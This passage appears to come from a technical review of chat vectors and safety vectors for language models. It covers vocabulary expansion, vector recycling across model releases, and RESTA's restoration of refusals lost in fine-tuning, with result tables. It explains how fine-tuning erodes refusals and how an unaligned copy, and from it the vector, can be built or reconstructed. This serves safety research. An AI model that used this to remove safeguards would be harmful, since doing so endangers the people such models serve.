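Neither Huang and colleagues nor Sarasua and colleagues tested over-refusal. Their models scored well on ordinary questions, so they were not refusing everything, but the benchmarks contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous. If a chat vector had made a model refuse such requests in Basque, the model's scores would have dropped little or not at all. Researchers have since tried safety vectors in several languages too. The risk of over-refusal is at least as great with these vectors, which are meant to carry only refusal.

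## When the vocabulary or the base model has changed

A chat vector is a set of changes to one particular base model. In most of the experiments described so far, the receiving model was that base model after further training, and every matrix still had the same shape. Developers often change more than this. They may add tokens for a new language, so some matrices no longer match, or they may want to use the old vector with a newer release of the base model.

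### Two matrices that no longer fit

A language model reads and writes tokens from a fixed list, its vocabulary. Developers usually compile this list from mostly English text, so words in many other languages break into small fragments, each of which takes the model a separate step to write. Vocabulary expansion adds tokens for the new language so that the model needs fewer steps. In *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) report that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 needs about three and a half times as many steps for Amharic text with its standard vocabulary as with an expanded one. Expansion made their adapted models two to six times faster.

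Two matrices depend on the size of the vocabulary. The embedding matrix has a row for each token, which represents the token as a list of numbers. The output matrix has a column for each token and is used to score every token as the possible next one. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Adding 10,000 more gives these matrices about 138,000 rows or columns, while those in the chat vector still have about 128,000. The usual solution is to leave both matrices out and add the vector everywhere else, as Huang and colleagues did with Breeze.

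The model then lacks whatever alignment training changed in those two matrices. Most of these changes may not matter much, but some affect the markers of the chat template, which are special tokens in the vocabulary. A base model has had little reason to learn what these markers mean, and if the addition skips the embedding matrix, the new chat model keeps the base model's embeddings for them.

### ElChat

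Yamaguchi and colleagues developed a method, ElChat, that avoids the chat vector altogether. One of their reasons was that some developers never release a base model. Microsoft, for example, withheld the base versions of Phi-3 and Phi-4 on safety grounds, so outsiders can't compute a chat vector for them. ElChat starts from the aligned model and has three steps:

1. Add 10,000 tokens to the vocabulary and continue pretraining on ordinary text in the new language, 500 million tokens in their experiments. Each new token starts with the average embedding of the old fragments that it replaces. Training changes only the embedding and output matrices, the two bottom layers and the two top layers.
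2. Merge the layers of this model with those of the original aligned model. The outermost layers get 70% of their weight from the language-trained model and 30% from the original, and the next layers in get half from each. The method moves along an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, though a plain weighted average gave similar results.
3. Copy the original embedding rows and output columns for the chat template's special tokens into the new model.

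For comparison, the researchers expanded the vocabulary of the base model, trained it in the same way and added the chat vector. They did this for seven languages: Amharic, Bengali, Burmese, Gujarati, Sinhala, Tamil and Telugu. The table gives averages over the seven. Translation scores are chrF, which measures the overlap in short character strings between a translation and a reference. The other scores are percentages.

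| Test | Qwen2.5 7B, aligned | Chat vector | ElChat | Llama 3.1 8B, aligned | Chat vector | ElChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English instruction-following (IFEval) | 70 | 39 | 54 | 73 | 38 | 47 |
| English school mathematics (GSM8K) | 70 | 50 | 70 | 84 | 33 | 58 |
| Reading questions, new language | 50 | 75 | 69 | 54 | 47 | 59 |
| Translation from English | 19 | 34 | 39 | 27 | 39 | 36 |
| TruthfulQA, new language | 36 | 56 | 56 | 36 | 25 | 37 |
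| ToxiGen, new language | 9 | 22 | 16 | 9 | 19 | 15 |

Neither the chat vector nor ElChat is clearly better in the new languages. On reading questions, the chat vector did better with Qwen2.5 but worse with Llama 3.1, where it fell below the unadapted model. On translation, it did worse with Qwen2.5 and better with Llama 3.1. ElChat was ahead in three of four cases on school mathematics problems in Bengali and Telugu, the only chat-style test in the new languages. With Llama 3.1, it solved 51% of the problems in Bengali and 41% in Telugu, compared with 31% and 24% for the chat vector.

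ElChat preserved the models' English ability much better than the chat vector did, although it also lost some. On GSM8K, ElChat matched the original Qwen2.5, while the chat vector scored 20 points lower. The chat vector did slightly better only on MT-Bench with Llama 3.1, scoring 3.04 out of 5 against ElChat's 2.92. The gap was widest with the newer Qwen3 14B, whose aligned version scored 65% on IFEval. Across the three languages tested, ElChat scored 59% to 61% and the chat vector 24% to 33%. For Amharic, the chat vector's 24% was lower than the 27% that the language-trained base model scored without a vector.

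The chat vector did much worse here than in Huang and colleagues' results, and the special tokens may be part of the reason. When Yamaguchi and colleagues left out the copying step with Llama 3.1, ElChat's IFEval score fell from 47% to 39% and its GSM8K score from 58% to 37%, close to the chat vector's 38% and 33%. Leaving out the merging step instead was about as harmful.

Training changed only the four outermost layers and the two token matrices, so the middle layers of the language-trained base model were still identical to the base model's. Adding the chat vector turns them into the aligned model's middle layers, which ElChat also keeps. The two methods therefore differ only in the outermost layers and the token matrices, which makes the comparison more informative. Copying the same special tokens into the chat-vector model might make up some of the difference, but the comparison does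 not include that variant.

### What ElChat's safety tests measured

Yamaguchi and colleagues report results on TruthfulQA, ToxiGen and ImplicitHate, three safety benchmarks translated into the new languages, none of which tests refusal. ToxiGen and ImplicitHate here measure how often the model assigns a higher probability to a benign sentence than to a hateful one. The chat vector beat ElChat on both of these by up to six points.

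The ToxiGen scores are not a reliable measure of alignment. The aligned models scored lowest, at 9%, and further training on ordinary text raised their scores to about 20% without merging or a chat vector. Adding the chat vector gave similar scores, 22% and 19%. Web text doesn't teach a model to refuse, so the improvement probably comes mostly from knowing the language better. A model that barely reads Burmese can't tell a benign Burmese sentence from a hateful one. It is unknown whether either method produces refusals in a language for which the model's vocabulary was expanded.

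### Adding the vector after training on news

A smaller change is to keep the vocabulary and only train the base model on new information. In *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024) collected about two million news articles published between December 2023 and September 2024 and trained Llama 3 8B on up to a billion tokens of them. They added the chat vector, which they call an "instruction residual", to the resulting model. They also trained the aligned model directly on the same news.

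The original aligned model followed every instruction in 35.3% of the IFEval prompts under strict scoring. Training it directly on news lowered this to 29.2% after 100 million tokens and 22.6% after a billion. Training the base model on news and then adding the residual gave 37.5% after either amount. The average score across all benchmarks was 62.9 for the original model. After a billion tokens, it was 58.0 with direct training and 63.1 with the residual. This supports the earlier finding from Chinese-language training that adding alignment after continual pretraining protects it from damage.

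The GSM8K result is an exception. The model with the residual solved 73.2% of the problems, nearly as many as the original's 75.1%. When the scoring also required the expected answer format, it got only 49.5%, compared with 75.0% for the original and 55.4% for the directly trained model. It could apparently still do the mathematics but had become less reliable at formatting the answer. Refusals also depend on producing a particular kind of response at the right moment, so a general average could hide a similar problem with refusals. Jindal and colleagues tested instruction-following, reasoning, knowledge and truthfulness, but not refusal.

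### Reusing a vector for the next release

Companies that publish open models often release a new base model before other developers have finished adapting the last one. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, proposed carrying the old alignment over:

new aligned model = new base model + (old aligned model − old base model).

The Meta researchers require the two base models to have the same architecture and the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. They added the vector from Llama 3 to the base version of Llama 3.1, using models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. On tests of knowledge, instruction-following, coding, mathematics and tool use, the larger model's average score was about 95% of that of Llama 3.1 Instruct, Meta's own aligned version. The researchers did not test refusal.

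At 70 billion weights, a developer who simply kept using the older Llama 3 Instruct would also have had about 95% of Llama 3.1 Instruct's performance, which makes the mixed model's 95% less impressive. Averaging the 12 scores that Cao and colleagues report for models of this size gives 75.9 for the mixed model, 76.2 for Llama 3 Instruct and 80.1 for Llama 3.1 Instruct. At 8 billion weights, the mixed model averaged 59.9, slightly above Llama 3 Instruct's 58.9, while Llama 3.1 Instruct averaged 66.3. The method did preserve what alignment training had taught, which matters most to someone who needs the new base model for another reason, such as knowledge that these benchmarks do not cover.

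Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, ran the same experiment on models with 8 billion weights and also tried it in reverse. They call moving a vector to a newer base model "recycling" and moving it to an older one "backporting". Backporting could help a group that has already adapted an older base model to its language and wants the benefit of newer alignment training.

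| Model (8 billion weights) | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 76.6 | 81.1 | 28.8 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1 base plus 3.0 vector | 83.3 | 79.8 | 29.9 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3.0 base plus 3.1 vector | 76.6 | 82.8 | 44.7 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 80.5 | 86.5 | 50.3 | 72.9 |

On MATH (competition problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), each mixed model scored much closer to the aligned model that supplied its vector than to the aligned version of its own base. The two base models scored within two points of each other on all four tests, so most of the difference between the Instruct versions seems to come from their alignment training, and adding the vector transferred much of it. IFEval scores were less predictable: the newer base model with the older vector scored higher than either official version, as Cao and colleagues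 also found at this size.

Lin and colleagues did not test refusal either. If refusal transfers as mathematical ability did, a recycled vector would give a new base model roughly the refusals of the old aligned model, including any gaps the company fixed in the newer aligned model. Backporting would then be the more useful direction for safety. This is only an analogy, but a single run of these public models on harmful prompts could check it.

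Such transfer may work partly because a company aligns successive releases in similar ways. Cao and colleagues compared the directions of several weight differences and found that the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 chat vectors were notably similar, which they attribute to shared training data. The Llama 3.1 chat vector was almost at right angles to the weight difference between the same base model and a DeepSeek reasoning model built from it, whose training data had little in common with Meta's.

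The same operation can move later fine-tuning from one aligned model to another. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct separately on Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish instructions and added each resulting weight change to Llama 3.1 Instruct. Accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU rose from 27.6% to 32.3% in Malagasy and from 27.7% to 43.2% in Turkish, but fell slightly in Sinhala, from 33.0% to 32.3%. Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals, so a transferred weight change could also weaken refusals in the receiving model, and Lin and colleagues' tests would not have detected this.

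### How far apart the base models can be

To find out when transfer fails, Lin and colleagues used five published pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, an open model. Three came from the first stage, on general web text, after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps. Two came from a shorter second stage, on higher-quality text with more science and mathematics, after 6,000 and 12,000 steps. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and added the resulting vectors to the other checkpoints. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved by three of the receiving models.

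| Source of the vector | Added to end of stage 1 | Added to stage 2, 6,000 steps | Added to stage 2, 12,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Stage 1, 300,000 steps | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| Stage 1, 600,000 steps | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| End of stage 1 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| Stage 2, 6,000 steps | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| Stage 2, 12,000 steps | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
| Direct fine-tuning instead | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

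Between the two stage 2 checkpoints, transfer worked about as well as direct fine-tuning, and slightly better in one direction. A vector from early in stage 1 made the same models much worse. The final checkpoint solved 65.5% of the problems on its own but 17.3% with the vector from 600,000 steps, even though that vector came from training on mathematics. Sharing an ancestor is therefore not enough for transfer to work, even when one model is a later version of the other.

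Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between models that lie close together in a connected region of low loss, and that more capable base models make better use of it. The experiment can't fully separate closeness from capability, since the two most capable checkpoints are also only 6,000 steps apart. But distance alone doesn't explain the results, because transfer between the same two checkpoints depended on its direction. The vector from the end of stage 1 raised the first stage 2 checkpoint's score by 4 points, while the vector going the other way lowered the end-of-stage-1 checkpoint's score by 2.

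In a separate test, a chat vector transferred instruction-following to an earlier checkpoint better than it transferred mathematics. The researchers added the full chat vector of the finished OLMo 2 7B to the checkpoint from the end of stage 1. The checkpoint's IFEval score rose from 15.7% to 68.3%, not far below the official aligned model's 75.6%, but its GSM8K score reached only 40.2%, compared with the official model's 85.3%. A base model that hasn't yet learned much mathematics probably can't get it from a chat vector, whereas following instructions may depend more on using abilities that the base model already has. Refusal might transfer as instruction-following does, but the researchers did not test it. The method also fails when the checkpoint is too early. On a much earlier one, which still scored at chance on MMLU, the vector barely changed the IFEval score and reduced MMLU from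 25.0% to 1.4%.

When a vector fits the new base model poorly, more training can fix the problem. After the vector from 300,000 steps was added to the last checkpoint, fine-tuning on the mathematics data raised the score from 19.6% to 78.6%. This was slightly better than fine-tuning without a vector, which reached 75.5%. Adding an old vector and then training briefly may therefore be a sensible way to update a model. For refusals, the choice of training data would matter, because ordinary data could remove some of the refusal behavior that the vector had just added.

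### Large and small vectors

Alignment usually has several stages, which can change the weights by very different amounts. Lin and colleagues give some idea of what each stage contributes. They added the weight differences from successive stages of Tülu 3, an openly documented aligned version of Llama 3.1 8B, to the Llama 3.0 base model. The model scored 69.1% on IFEval with the vector from supervised fine-tuning alone and 82.9% with the vector that also included preference optimisation (DPO). Including a final stage of reinforcement learning left IFEval almost unchanged at 82.4% but raised GSM8K from 81.1% to 85.1%.

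Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple before Integration*, measured how large such changes are. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on the same data with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program rewards the model for correct answers. They then calculated the length of each task vector in each layer (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The supervised vector's length was about 15 to 20 in most layers, while the RLVR vector's stayed below 1. Overall, the supervised vector was about 30 times as long.

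This matters when adding both vectors. Suppose the supervised vector has length 30, the RLVR vector has length 1, and the two are at right angles. Their sum has length √(30² + 1²), or about 30.02, barely longer than the supervised vector alone. Raising the supervised coefficient from 1 to 1.05 changes the weights by 1.5, more than adding the entire RLVR vector does. One shared coefficient therefore mostly controls the supervised part. Yuan and colleagues report that standard merging methods, including DARE, worked poorly in this setting.

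But a short vector can have a large effect. Adding the RLVR vector to the base model at a coefficient of 1 fully reproduces the model that reinforcement learning produced. Multiplying the vector by 30 to match the other one's length would push the weights far beyond where training took them. Yuan and colleagues instead keep the largest 30% of the entries in each vector, rescale the result to the original length, and search for a separate coefficient for each vector. The search favours coefficients for which the merged model gives consistent answers and assigns high probability to its own text, and it doesn't require reference answers. It took about 20 GPU hours, compared with more than 600 for methods that train both abilities together.

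They also found that the two vectors had opposite signs at 44.9% of positions, which they describe as severe interference. That seems too strong, since two unrelated vectors would have opposite signs at about half of all positions by chance. Keeping only the largest tenth of the supervised changes reduced the conflict with the largest RLVR changes from 48.3% to 7.1%, but deleting nine-tenths of them at random would have reduced it to about 5%, because a deleted change can't conflict with anything. The evidence for interference is therefore weaker than the evidence for the difference in size.

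An ordinary chat vector contains the changes from all of its alignment stages, and scaling it by a single coefficient keeps their proportions the same. Deleting entries by size does not. If refusals came mainly from a later stage with small changes, deleting the smallest entries could remove much of the refusal behavior and leave most of the general helpfulness. Leaving out the output matrix might also affect the stages unequally, because Yuan and colleagues found that large changes were more common there after reinforcement learning (4.38%) than after supervised fine-tuning (0.48%).

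All of these measurements come from models trained for mathematics. The factor of 30 may be quite different for refusal training, which usually relies on people's preferences instead of a program that checks answers. Yuan and colleagues tested reasoning and knowledge, not refusal, so their results don't provide a coefficient for a safety vector, but they do suggest that the vector's length is a poor guide to how strongly developers should apply it.

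## Adding a safety vector after fine-tuning has weakened refusals

*Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) proposed RESTA, short for "restoring safety through task arithmetic". The method is meant to restore refusals lost in fine-tuning by adding a safety vector, which is a weight difference, to the fine-tuned model without training it further. A developer could instead repeat the alignment training, but this would take data and computing time and might damage the skill learned in fine-tuning.

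### How much of the vector to add

RESTA starts from an assumption about what fine-tuning does to the weights. Bhardwaj and colleagues treat the fine-tuning update as a wanted change, which teaches the task, plus an unwanted step backwards along the safety vector:

fine-tuned model = aligned model + wanted change − λ × safety vector.

The positive number λ (lambda) stands for the amount of safety lost. The repair adds the safety vector with a scaling coefficient γ (gamma):

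repaired model = fine-tuned model + γ × safety vector

= aligned model + wanted change − (λ − γ) × safety vector.

If γ equals λ, the last term disappears and the model keeps both its new skill and its old refusals. If γ is smaller than λ, the repair is only partial. If γ is larger, the model ends up further along the safety vector than the original aligned model was, and it may start to refuse harmless requests.

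A developer can't calculate λ from the weights alone, because comparing them before and after fine-tuning gives only the total change. Suppose a model has two weights, fine-tuning moves them from (1.2, 1.7) to (1.44, 1.92), and the safety vector is (0.1, −0.2). The update is (0.24, 0.22), which could be a wanted change of (0.3, 0.1) with λ = 0.6 or a wanted change of (0.26, 0.18) with λ = 0.2. Adding half the safety vector would be slightly too little in the first case and far too much in the second. Projecting the update onto the safety vector gives a λ of 0.4, but this is correct only if the wanted change is perpendicular to the safety vector, and neither of these is. In practice, a developer has to try several values of γ and measure the results.

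Using a single λ is also a simplification, because fine-tuning may weaken refusals more in some layers than in others, or through changes that do not lie along the safety vector. Adding the vector could still help by strengthening refusals in a different way, so a successful repair does not prove that fine-tuning moved the weights backwards along the vector.

### Why subtract an unaligned counterpart

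Bhardwaj and colleagues decided against using the chat vector as the safety vector because RLHF and DPO train helpfulness and refusal together. A fine-tuned chat model already has the whole chat vector in its weights, so adding half of it again would amplify everything that alignment changed, including habits such as answering in English.

Subtracting an unaligned counterpart from the aligned model gives a safety vector. The counterpart is a copy of the aligned model that has been trained further to remove its refusals while leaving its general ability mostly intact. Both models are helpful, so the subtraction cancels most of the helpfulness and leaves mainly refusal. A developer needs only one such vector for each aligned model and can reuse it for every model fine-tuned from that model.

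The cancellation is imperfect because the counterpart also learns other things from its training, such as a style of answering. Later researchers have tried to refine the vector for this reason, though *LSSF* (2026) and *SafeGene* (2026) still begin by comparing an aligned model with a degraded copy. The counterpart also answers harmful requests, so its makers have to keep it secure. They have to secure the vector too, because anyone who has both the vector and the aligned model can reconstruct the counterpart.

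### Results on Llama 2

Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five harmless datasets. Three contained general instructions, in Chinese, Hindi and English, one contained programming exercises, and one contained GSM8K mathematics problems. About half of the training data for the Chinese and Hindi models was in English. They fine-tuned on each dataset once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. They made one safety vector for the LoRA models and another for the fully fine-tuned models, and used a γ of 0.5 throughout.

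The main test used CATQA, a new set of 550 harmful questions in 11 categories based on the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. GPT-4 judged the answers. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat had an unsafe rate of 2.18%. The table shows the unsafe rates after fine-tuning and after adding the safety vector, with the share of safety recovered.

| Fine-tuning data | LoRA | With vector | Recovered | Full fine-tuning | With vector | Recovered |
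|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 36.03% | 14.98% | 62% | 28.87% | 7.09% | 82% |
| Hindi | 21.16% | 6.20% | 79% | 8.04% | 1.27% | 116% |
| English | 33.21% | 13.54% | 63% | 33.98% | 9.38% | 77% |
| Code | 46.39% | 20.93% | 58% | 26.98% | 3.85% | 93% |
| Mathematics | 31.07% | 10.46% | 71% | 12.91% | 1.82% | 103% |
| Average | 33.57% | 13.22% | 65% | 22.16% | 4.68% | 87% |

On average, adding the vector restored about 65% of the lost safety after LoRA and 87% after full fine-tuning. With the vector added, the average LoRA model still gave harmful answers about six times as often as the original model.

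Within each type of training, the vector reversed a smaller share of the damage when fine-tuning had done more of it. This is expected with a fixed coefficient, since a coefficient of γ cancels only a fraction γ/λ of the backward step, which shrinks as λ grows. A second experiment also suggests that 0.5 was too low for some of the models. Bhardwaj and colleagues varied γ for a model fine-tuned on Chinese instructions and found that its safety rose to about the level of the original Llama 2 as γ approached 1, with little loss of task performance. They didn't measure over-refusal at any strength, so it's unclear at what point the model began to refuse harmless requests.

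### Testing on other harmful questions

One weakness of the CATQA results is that 100 of the 550 questions were also used to make the safety vector. The vector might have improved the model's answers to those questions and done little for the rest. The average drop of 17.5 points after full fine-tuning equals about 96 questions, and the LoRA drop of 20.4 points about 112, so the 100 reused questions could in principle account for nearly all the improvement.

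HARMFULQA is a cleaner test because its topics, such as science and history, do not overlap with the CATQA categories. Bhardwaj and colleagues used 196 of its questions, along with 200 each from ADVERSARIALQA, a set of harmful instructions, and DANGEROUSQA, a set of toxic questions. The following averages over the five fine-tuning datasets are recalculated from the individual results.

| Test | Original | LoRA | With vector | Recovered | Full fine-tuning | With vector | Recovered |
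|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATQA | 2.18% | 33.57% | 13.22% | 65% | 22.16% | 4.68% | 87% |
| HARMFULQA | 1.53% | 18.21% | 5.85% | 74% | 10.60% | 1.54% | 100% |
| ADVERSARIALQA | 1.51% | 29.74% | 10.28% | 69% | 16.49% | 3.57% | 86% |
| DANGEROUSQA | 1.51% | 7.83% | 2.46% | 85% | 5.69% | 0.75% | 118% |

The vector recovered a larger share of safety on HARMFULQA than on CATQA, so the reused questions do not explain its success. But the link between damage and recovery is weaker on HARMFULQA. With LoRA, the code model had lost the most safety but recovered 75% of it, compared with 62% for the Chinese model. The 118% recovery on DANGEROUSQA is probably due to chance, since the difference between 0.75% and 1.51% is one or two questions out of 200.

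For full fine-tuning, Bhardwaj and colleagues report that the average unsafe rate fell from 12.03% to 2.59% on ADVERSARIALQA and from 4.84% to 0.65% on DANGEROUSQA, but these averages don't match their own individual results. In the abstract, they also give a fall from 9.2% to 1.5% across the three additional tests, whereas the individual results give a fall from 10.9% to 2.0%. The corrected figures still show a strong effect. For LoRA, the abstract's fall from 18.6% to 5.1% includes an extra step called DARE, and the vector alone lowered the rate to 6.2%.

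### Dropping and rescaling the update

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE (drop and rescale), the random deletion method that Valero and colleagues tried when merging models. DARE deletes each entry of a weight difference with probability p and divides the rest by 1 − p. Bhardwaj and colleagues applied it to the fine-tuning update with p = 0.3 before adding the safety vector, which removed about 30% of the changes and multiplied the others by 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

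The rescaling keeps the expected output of a layer the same. Each output is a sum of weights multiplied by inputs, so a weight change Δw contributes Δw × x for an input x. With DARE, this contribution survives with probability 1 − p and is then 1/(1 − p) times as large. Its expected value is

(1 − p) × Δw × x ÷ (1 − p) = Δw × x.

In any single draw the output will differ from this value. The variance of each contribution is the contribution squared times p/(1 − p), which is about 0.43 when p is 0.3 but 99 when p is 0.99. With thousands of inputs, these random errors largely cancel as long as the individual changes are small. Yu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning usually changed weights by no more than 0.002, and that deleting 90% or sometimes 99% of these changes caused little loss of ability. DARE no longer worked after continual pretraining, which produced changes of around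 0.03. A change 15 times as large has 225 times the variance, which may explain the failure.

By the same reasoning, DARE shouldn't restore much safety on its own, because its rescaling also preserves the expected effect of the part of the fine-tuning update that reduces safety. Bhardwaj and colleagues' results show little benefit from DARE, although they suggest that deleting entries makes the safety vector more effective. DARE alone lowered the average unsafe rate on CATQA from 33.57% to 31.50% for LoRA and left it almost unchanged for full fine-tuning. Adding DARE to the safety vector lowered the average unsafe rate over all four tests from 8.0% to 6.9% for LoRA and raised it from 2.6% to 2.8% for full fine-tuning. Differences this small could also come from which entries were randomly deleted.

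### The cost to the new skill

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested each model on its own task, using HumanEval (short programming problems) for code, GSM8K for mathematics, and multiple-choice or classification tests for the three languages. Adding the vector without DARE lowered the fine-tuned models' scores by an average of 2.41% (about 0.8 points) after LoRA and 0.47% (about 0.1 points) after full fine-tuning.

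| Test | Llama 2 | LoRA | With vector | Full fine-tuning | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 61.4 | 65.0 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 65.8 |
| Hindi | 35.6 | 41.5 | 40.6 | 43.2 | 43.0 |
| English | 87.0 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Code | 11.6 | 15.9 | 14.6 | 18.3 | 17.7 |
| Mathematics | 22.7 | 26.4 | 26.4 | 31.4 | 31.8 |

Llama 2 already earned much of each score before fine-tuning, so a small relative loss can be a larger share of what fine-tuning added. LoRA raised the five scores by a total of 20.4 points over the original Llama 2, and adding the vector removed 3.9 of those points, or 19% of the gain. After full fine-tuning, the vector removed only about 1% of the gain. The largest relative loss, 7.7% on code after LoRA, is a difference of two of HumanEval's 164 problems. The vector lowered scores only slightly in these experiments, but the tests are too small to measure the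 loss precisely.

### Refusals in Chinese and Vietnamese

To see whether the repair works in other languages, Bhardwaj and colleagues translated CATQA into Chinese and Vietnamese and had fluent speakers correct the translations. They tested the two models they had fine-tuned on Chinese and English instructions. The table gives the average unsafe rate of these models, with their English results for comparison.

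| Language of the questions | Original | LoRA | With vector | Recovered | Full fine-tuning | With vector | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.18% | 34.62% | 14.26% | 63% | 31.43% | 8.24% | 79% |
| Vietnamese | 10.20% | 53.59% | 27.39% | 60% | 45.46% | 24.09% | 61% |
| Chinese | 15.32% | 55.13% | 37.78% | 44% | 51.93% | 27.39% | 67% |

A safety vector made from English questions clearly increased refusals in Chinese and Vietnamese, but the repaired models still answered from a quarter to more than a third of the harmful questions. Llama 2 was already less safe in those languages before fine-tuning, so there were fewer refusals to restore. Sarasua and colleagues found a similar gap with a mostly English chat vector, which produced far more refusals in English than in Basque.

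The repaired rate of 27.39% appears twice in the table, with the same pair of individual model rates behind it each time, so one of the pairs may be a copying error. The 61% recovery in Vietnamese after full fine-tuning and the 44% recovery in Chinese after LoRA do not depend on those numbers.

### Replications on newer models

All of these results come from one model with 7 billion weights, released in 2023. Several teams have since run RESTA on newer models, usually as a baseline for their own repair methods. These teams had no stake in making RESTA look good, but they also had less reason than its inventors to find the best settings for it, so their results may underestimate the method.

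In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune four aligned models on GSM8K and on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. The data behind the original safety vector was unavailable, so they made new vectors from other data. They tried coefficients from 0.1 to 0.5 and found that 0.5 worked best. The table shows task accuracy and the share of responses to DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, that Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 judged unsafe.

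| Model and task | Accuracy: original | Fine-tuned | With vector | Unsafe: original | Fine-tuned | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 22.7 | 27.4 | 24.9 | 5.0% | 27.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, PubMedQA | 55.2 | 72.6 | 57.1 | 5.0% | 12.5% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 73.8 | 78.2 | 74.2 | 11.3% | 28.3% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PubMedQA | 74.4 | 78.8 | 75.7 | 11.3% | 23.5% | 10.3% |
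| Qwen2 7B, GSM8K | 58.4 | 70.1 | 60.7 | 18.2% | 25.3% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2 7B, PubMedQA | 73.6 | 79.6 | 75.8 | 18.2% | 26.0% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 54.6 | 77.0 | 56.3 | 14.2% | 22.1% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PubMedQA | 73.2 | 78.8 | 74.2 | 14.2% | 20.2% | 15.7% |

Based on averages over the eight rows, the vector recovered about 89% of the lost safety, more than in the original LoRA experiments. But it also removed 83% of the accuracy that fine-tuning had added, compared with 19% in those experiments. In most rows, the repaired model resembles the original aligned model in both accuracy and safety, as if the vector had largely reversed the fine-tuning. Scores for general knowledge and instruction-following fell by at most 1.2 points, so the vector mostly harmed performance on the newly learned task.

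The safety gains also varied with the test. On HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests, the vector recovered about 91% of the lost safety for the two Llama models but only 17% for the two Qwen models. For Qwen2 fine-tuned on PubMedQA, the unsafe rate on this test rose from 13.2% to 14.8%. DARE had a larger effect in Djuhera and colleagues' experiments than in the original ones. For Qwen2 on PubMedQA, adding it made the model safer but less accurate.

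*EnchTable* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied RESTA mainly to models that other developers had fine-tuned and published. Its unsafe rates are averages over four sets of harmful questions, including the English CATQA, and a different model judged the responses.

| Fine-tuned model | Unsafe | With vector | Task score | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, code | 80.2% | 2.0% | 67.4 | 61.6 |
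| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 47.1% | 4.2% | 59.7 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, medicine | 8.3% | 23.3% | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, code | 32.4% | 5.6% | 68.3 | 66.2 |
| Mistral 7B, general and code | 64.8% | 64.5% | 40.6 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, code (LoRA) | 27.3% | 27.6% | 60.1 | 60.1 |

The safety vector worked very well on the code models built from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The Llama 3 code model became slightly safer than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had an unsafe rate of 3.0%. On the mathematics model, the vector restored refusals but lowered accuracy by 15 points.

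Adding the safety vector had almost no effect on the last two models. Their task scores are the same to three digits before and after the repair, which suggests that the vector was too small to affect either model, an extreme case of under-correction. A larger coefficient might have worked. For the LoRA model, the unsafe rate on CATQA alone fell only from 28.7% to 28.2%. On the same questions, the rate for Bhardwaj and colleagues' LoRA model for code had fallen from 46.4% to 20.9%, so a coefficient that works for one model can have almost no effect on another.

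The medical model is harder to explain. Its unsafe rate nearly tripled, and it lost 12 points on medical exam questions, so under-correction can't be the reason. The effect also differed between tests, with the unsafe rate falling from 22.3% to 10.8% on one set of harmful questions but rising from 11.8% to 42.5% on CATQA. The vector may have damaged the model enough to interfere with its remaining refusals. Wu and colleagues saw something similar with their own, more refined safety vector. As they increased its strength, a code model's unsafe rate fell at first and then began to rise. Adding too much of a safety vector can therefore make a model less safe, as well as more likely to refuse harmless requests.

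Wu and colleagues also allow for models fine-tuned directly from a base model, so in some of these cases RESTA may have added refusals for the first time. Such a model has no earlier safe state to recover, and λ has no clear meaning for it. Adding the vector may still work, much as a chat vector can make a base model refuse.

*Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025), a third comparison, also found low rates of harmful answers with RESTA, but very large performance losses on three fine-tuning tasks, including translating English into computer commands. The paper attributes these losses to adding the safety vector to all of the model's weights. Across the replications, RESTA often restores refusals, but its performance losses aren't reliably as small on other models and tasks as they were on Llama 2.

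### Models trained to reason

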